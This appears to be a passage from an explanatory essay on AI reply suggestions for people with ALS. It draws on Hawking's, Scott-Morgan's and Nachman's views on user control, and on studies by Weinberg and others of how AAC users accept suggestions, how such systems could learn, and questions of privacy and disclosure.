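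VoxAI works much like the loop that Nachman described in 2020. A microphone picks up the conversation, the software offers three possible replies, and the user selects one by eye. An avatar that looks and sounds like the user then speaks it. The replies draw on what the software has learned about the person, according to *How digital twins are helping people with motor neurone disease speak* by D-ID, the company working with the foundation on the avatar. Intel's papers had left this personal style for future work.

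D-ID describes the aim as a reply within a few seconds. Reading three twelve-word replies would take about nine seconds at the 240 words a minute assumed earlier, so users would have to skim or the replies would have to be shorter. Offering three replies instead of five saves reading time but lowers the chance that one of them is right.

Muller gave his answers to Observer through VoxAI, so at least one person with ALS has used it outside a laboratory test. The Intel papers report no comparable use. But Muller is VoxAI's developer, and the interview does not show how often he accepts its suggestions in ordinary conversation or how much he edits them.

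The foundation is also working with technology companies on a wider effort to help people with ALS communicate and keep their sense of identity, Horak reported in *Initiative to use AI technologies to improve communication in ALS*. Muller now leads the technical side of the foundation's CANDOR programme, according to the MND Association's *Mr Bernard Muller*. His research there concerns dysarthric speech, which is slurred by muscle weakness and which ordinary speech software often fails to recognise. Better recognition would let people who can still speak a little use their own words for longer before they need suggested ones.

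## How much the AI should say for the user

### Hawking and Scott-Morgan

Hawking and Scott-Morgan wanted almost opposite things from Nachman's software. Hawking had used his old system for about 20 years, and Nachman joked to Koetsier that Hawking wanted to predict his word predictor. She told ZDNet that he kept complaining about the new system even after she showed him measurements of how much better it was.

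Hawking had good reasons for this. The measurements compared two predictors, while he cared about how well he could write with each. A predictor he knew by heart let him plan his next selections. Nachman said Hawking needed to control every letter, yet he used word prediction all the time, so he seems to have wanted to know in advance what the software would do. He also wrote books and lectures on physics, where a nearly right word can be wrong, and his readers would take every word as his.

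This control made his speech slow. People would wait minutes for a sentence from Stephen Hawking, but most AAC users can't count on that kind of patience. Weinberg, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'*, cite earlier research in which listeners saw AAC users as less capable or less engaged when their devices lagged behind the conversation.

Scott-Morgan worried most about this delay, because sarcasm doesn't work after a long pause. He told Nachman that he thought of himself as "partly human, partly AI" and would let the software nudge him. She told Koetsier that he asked why they should think about him controlling an AI at all, when he and the AI could evolve together. If it suggested something he would not have said but found interesting, that would become part of him and the AI. She gave a similar account in Tech For Good's *March of the cyborgs*, in which Peter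 2.0 was about "me and the AI becoming what Peter 2.0 is".

There is also a good argument for letting the AI choose some of the words. People pick up phrases from their friends and still regard them as their own. And a joke that arrives 90 seconds late isn't the joke Scott-Morgan meant to make, even if he chose every letter. For someone who expresses himself through timing, a fast reply in slightly different words may be closer to what he intended.

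Nearly all of this comes from Nachman. Scott-Morgan's own words fit her account but are much more general. At 16 he wrote essays about linking his brain to an electronic one, predicting that "together we will be far more intelligent than the sum of our parts", according to Input's *New frontiers*. He told Intel that he would continue to evolve, "dying as a human, living as a cyborg". Aylett and colleagues' 2022 paper, which he co-wrote, discusses "transitioning cyborg", his phrase for his growing reliance on AI. He does not say in any of these statements how he would feel about speaking a sentence that he had not thought of. Nachman told Koetsier that Scott-Morgan's attitude was far from that of many people with ALS she had talked to, so a system designed around it might not suit them.

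### Nachman's position

Nachman admitted that her eight years with Hawking had biased her when she first discussed control with Scott-Morgan. She came to accept much of his view, but not all of it. She told Koetsier that the system was "not an automated chat bot that's going to speak for you". The user has something to say, and the software should help him say it sooner.

Nachman thought the right amount of control depended on the task. Someone writing a book wants to choose every word, while someone chatting with a friend mainly wants to keep the conversation going. *It's Complicated* (2026), a paper on designing AI-powered AAC, similarly distinguishes situations that call for specific wording from those where the gist is enough. It adds that users must always be able to enter words that software can't easily predict, such as names and passwords.

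The task can change mid-conversation, though. A chat about the weekend may turn into an apology or a medical decision, and the user then needs more control immediately. A setting for "book" or "chat" would be too coarse to handle these changes. Nachman's design handled them by letting Scott-Morgan go back to typing letters whenever the suggestions failed.

She also thought that having the final choice was not enough. She told The Next Web that if people are "limited in what they can do, you're really not giving them the control". A user who can pick from five replies, none of which he would have said, has a choice but very little control. The same argument works against Hawking's approach, because a user who controls every letter but can't finish before the subject changes is also limited in what he can say.

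Intel's August 2020 profile describes Nachman as wanting to preserve human control while giving the AI more agency. These aims conflict unless the AI can only make proposals. She seems to have had roughly that limit in mind, though she also told The Next Web that the AI might temporarily take control to speed up a conversation, as long as this did not permanently change how it worked.

In later interviews, Nachman put more weight on the user's own voice. In a December 2020 podcast, which Intel wrote up on its blog, she said her team was not trying to automate people out of the loop but to give them tools "that enable their voice to come out". In a later Intel podcast, she argued for combining what people and AI each do well instead of trying to replicate people. According to the summary of her Pondering AI interview, she stressed designing for authenticity over expediency. Her position probably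 changed very little, although these remarks could be read as a retreat from Scott-Morgan's idea of merging with the machine. She had already raised the problem of expediency in August 2020.

### Expedient choices

Nachman worried mainly that the software would learn from replies Scott-Morgan chose for speed. Selecting a reply takes a glance, while writing one can take more than a minute, so he would often be tempted to accept a reply that wasn't what he wanted to say. If the software treated each selection as a success, it would offer more replies of the same kind. Over time, she said, he would feel more and more "boxed in". Intel's blog compares the software to a host who mistakes a guest's politeness for enthusiasm and serves the same unwanted treat at every visit.

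Nachman's remedy was for Scott-Morgan to flag a reply with his eyes whenever he picked it only because it was quick. Later, when he had time, the system would play back the flagged moments and he would enter what he had wanted to say. The software would then learn from the corrected replies.

An example with invented figures shows why the second step matters. Suppose he wants a witty reply in 60 of 100 turns of conversation and a plain one in the other 40. The software offers a suitable witty reply in only 30 of the 60 turns, so he settles for a plain one in the other 30.

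| What the software learns from | Witty replies | All replies | Share witty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every selection | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Selections without a flag | 30 | 70 | 43% |
| All selections, with flagged ones corrected | 60 | 100 | 60% |

Dropping the flagged replies helps but still understates his wit, because each one took the place of a joke he wanted to make, and only the corrections restore those jokes.

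The error also grows if the software keeps learning. Suppose it next offers wit only as often as it found wit in the last 100 turns. If it learned from every selection, he would get a witty reply in 18 of the 60 turns where he wanted one, then in about 11, and eventually in almost none. If it dropped the flagged replies, it would end up offering wit in about a third of turns. With corrections, it would keep offering wit in 60% of turns, but he would still get his joke in only 36 of the 60, because the software would have learned how often he likes to joke but not when.

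Flagging thirty replies would take Scott-Morgan 12 seconds, at 0.4 seconds for each extra glance. Correcting them, at 12 words each, would take about 45 minutes at the 8.1 words a minute that Google measured for one gaze typist, and 100 turns might be a single evening with friends. He could instead correct a random ten of the thirty and have the software count each one three times. This would take about 15 minutes and keep the share right on average, but the software would have fewer of his jokes to learn from. He would also have to remember what he had wanted to say, and a reply written the next day may be more polished than the one he would have made at the table.

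The flag would suit Scott-Morgan's view of himself at least as well as it suits Hawking's. Scott-Morgan did not mind saying things he would not have thought of, but he might still have had replies to correct. He could flag a dull reply that he took because he was in a hurry, and leave a surprising one unflagged because he liked it. Without the flag, the two choices would look the same in the software's data.

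Nachman told ZDNet that her team was designing the flag into the system, but there is no public evidence that anyone built or tested it. The models in Intel's later papers learned from general conversations rather than one user's selections, so the problem had not yet arisen.

### What AAC users did with suggestions

Tobias Weinberg, a Cornell Tech researcher who lost his speech as a teenager, has led two studies that test these positions with current language models. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024) looked at jokes, where timing matters most. The team interviewed seven AAC users, five of whom then tried joke-writing interfaces in staged conversations of about 6 to 12 minutes. The most automatic interface showed a single joke based on the conversation so far. Another let users select the remarks they wanted to joke about.

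Two of the four people who tried the automatic interface said they liked it most because it was simple. One of them let it answer whether she liked pineapple on pizza. When asked how well the AI matched her intentions, she said that it matched them "and also influenced it". Weinberg and colleagues concluded that AAC users will trade agency for efficiency when timing is critical.

The ratings were mixed. The interface that let users select remarks scored best for matching their intentions and for timing, so more control did not make it seem slower. It scored worst for helpfulness, partly because two participants found scrolling difficult. Participants also used the same interface in very different ways. One asked the automatic version for at least 24 new jokes, used three of them with edits, and otherwise wrote their own. Another, who typed by gaze, ignored its suggestions, probably because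 his on-screen keyboard covered them. With five participants, the study is better evidence that preferences vary than that any one design is best.

In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2025) studied one user, Weinberg himself, for much longer. For seven months he logged everything he typed in face-to-face conversation, except a few remarks he deliberately left out. The team filtered the 19,764 messages and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on them. He then used its suggestions for three months, accepting as many words of each as he liked.

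He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%. He was a third faster with them, averaging 41.7 words a minute compared with 31.4 without. But he chose when to accept a suggestion and his speed varied enormously, so he may have accepted them in messages that were quick to write anyway. He rated his control over how the app represented his voice at 3.94 out of 5.

These figures look reassuring about authorship, but they are little help in judging how readily someone like Scott-Morgan would accept a suggestion just to save time. Weinberg types on a phone with his fingers, so rejecting a suggestion takes him a few seconds, while it could take a gaze typist more than a minute. Even so, Weinberg noticed that the suggestions drew him towards familiar topics and words, and felt that they narrowed what he said. But he also once accepted an ending to a sentence about research that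 was accurate, though he had not initially intended to write it. This is close to what Scott-Morgan hoped for.

The study also found that the software could lose a user's wit in a way Nachman's remedy would not catch. Weinberg knew the app was recording him, so he swore less and held back dark jokes. When he wanted to complain about a neighbour, he switched to an ordinary notes app. The training data therefore understated his humour before the model had suggested anything, and he had no bad suggestion to flag. He also filtered out swearing deliberately, because he did not trust the model to judge when it was appropriate and preferred to keep those remarks for himself. That gave him more control over his rudest jokes, but he had to type them without help.

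Another approach lets the user determine part of every word. In *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*, Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026) simulated a user who enters mostly first letters, such as "h-w-t-g-o-a-p" for "he wanted to go out and play". Google's Gemini 3 Pro then offered five full sentences. When it also had information about the scene, the speaker's emotion and the purpose of the remark, one of the five had the right meaning up to 88% of the time, about twice the rate without that context.

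No AAC users took part, and another language model rated whether the meanings matched. Matching the meaning might have been enough for Scott-Morgan in a conversation, but not for Hawking when he was writing a book. The saving is also smaller than it looks, because the 60-character reply from the earlier example would take 11 to 13 selections, only slightly fewer than the 15 assumed for word prediction, and the user would still have to read the five sentences.

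### The other person in the conversation

Software that follows a conversation has to record people who may not have agreed to it. *It's Complicated* leaves open whether AAC users, or the people around them, would want this. In the later Intel podcast, Nachman suggested that a system collect as little as possible beyond what it needs for its inferences. Older people in her team's research would accept a system that could detect whether they were managing at home, but not a camera, so the team tried to detect movement from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals.

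That principle is harder to apply to suggested replies, because the software needs the other person's actual words. If it deleted them after each reply, it could not play back the flagged moments for correction. Nachman's remedy would thus protect the user's voice but give the other person less privacy. The software would intrude less if it kept only the flagged moments, stored them on the user's own computer, and deleted them once he had corrected them.

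Weinberg's app recorded only his side of conversations, and the model saw only the message he was typing. This kept his friends' words out of the system, though the team chose the design mainly because they could not reliably tell where one conversation ended and the next began. The lack of context made the suggestions worse, and they were useless in 66 of 68 messages while he helped a friend fix some code. The model also exposed private information about Weinberg, bringing up his religious background when he was introducing himself to an academic.

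It is less clear whether listeners should know which words the software suggested. Listeners who will act on an answer have an interest in knowing. A doctor asking about consent needs the patient's own decision, and an employer should not hear about an invented job, like the one Intel's model made up in one test. But a label on every suggested sentence could lead people to discount what a disabled person says. In earlier research that Weinberg and colleagues cite, AAC users feared that AI-generated replies would make them look lazy or inauthentic.

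Labels might also fail to show how much influence the user had over a sentence. Weinberg and colleagues cite another study by Draxler and colleagues, in which people felt more ownership of AI-written text when they had more influence over it, but personalising the text was not enough. A suggested sentence that the user steered and edited may be more his own than one he accepted unread, yet both would carry the same label. It seems better to tell regular conversation partners that the software suggests replies, and to have the user type or confirm anything important.

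Telling people in general about the AI does not remove all doubt, however. A friend who knew about Weinberg's app told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." Nachman's flag might help if the user could also speak it aloud, as other people say "sort of" when a phrase isn't quite right. The friend would then know which words to take less literally, and the user would not have to label the rest.
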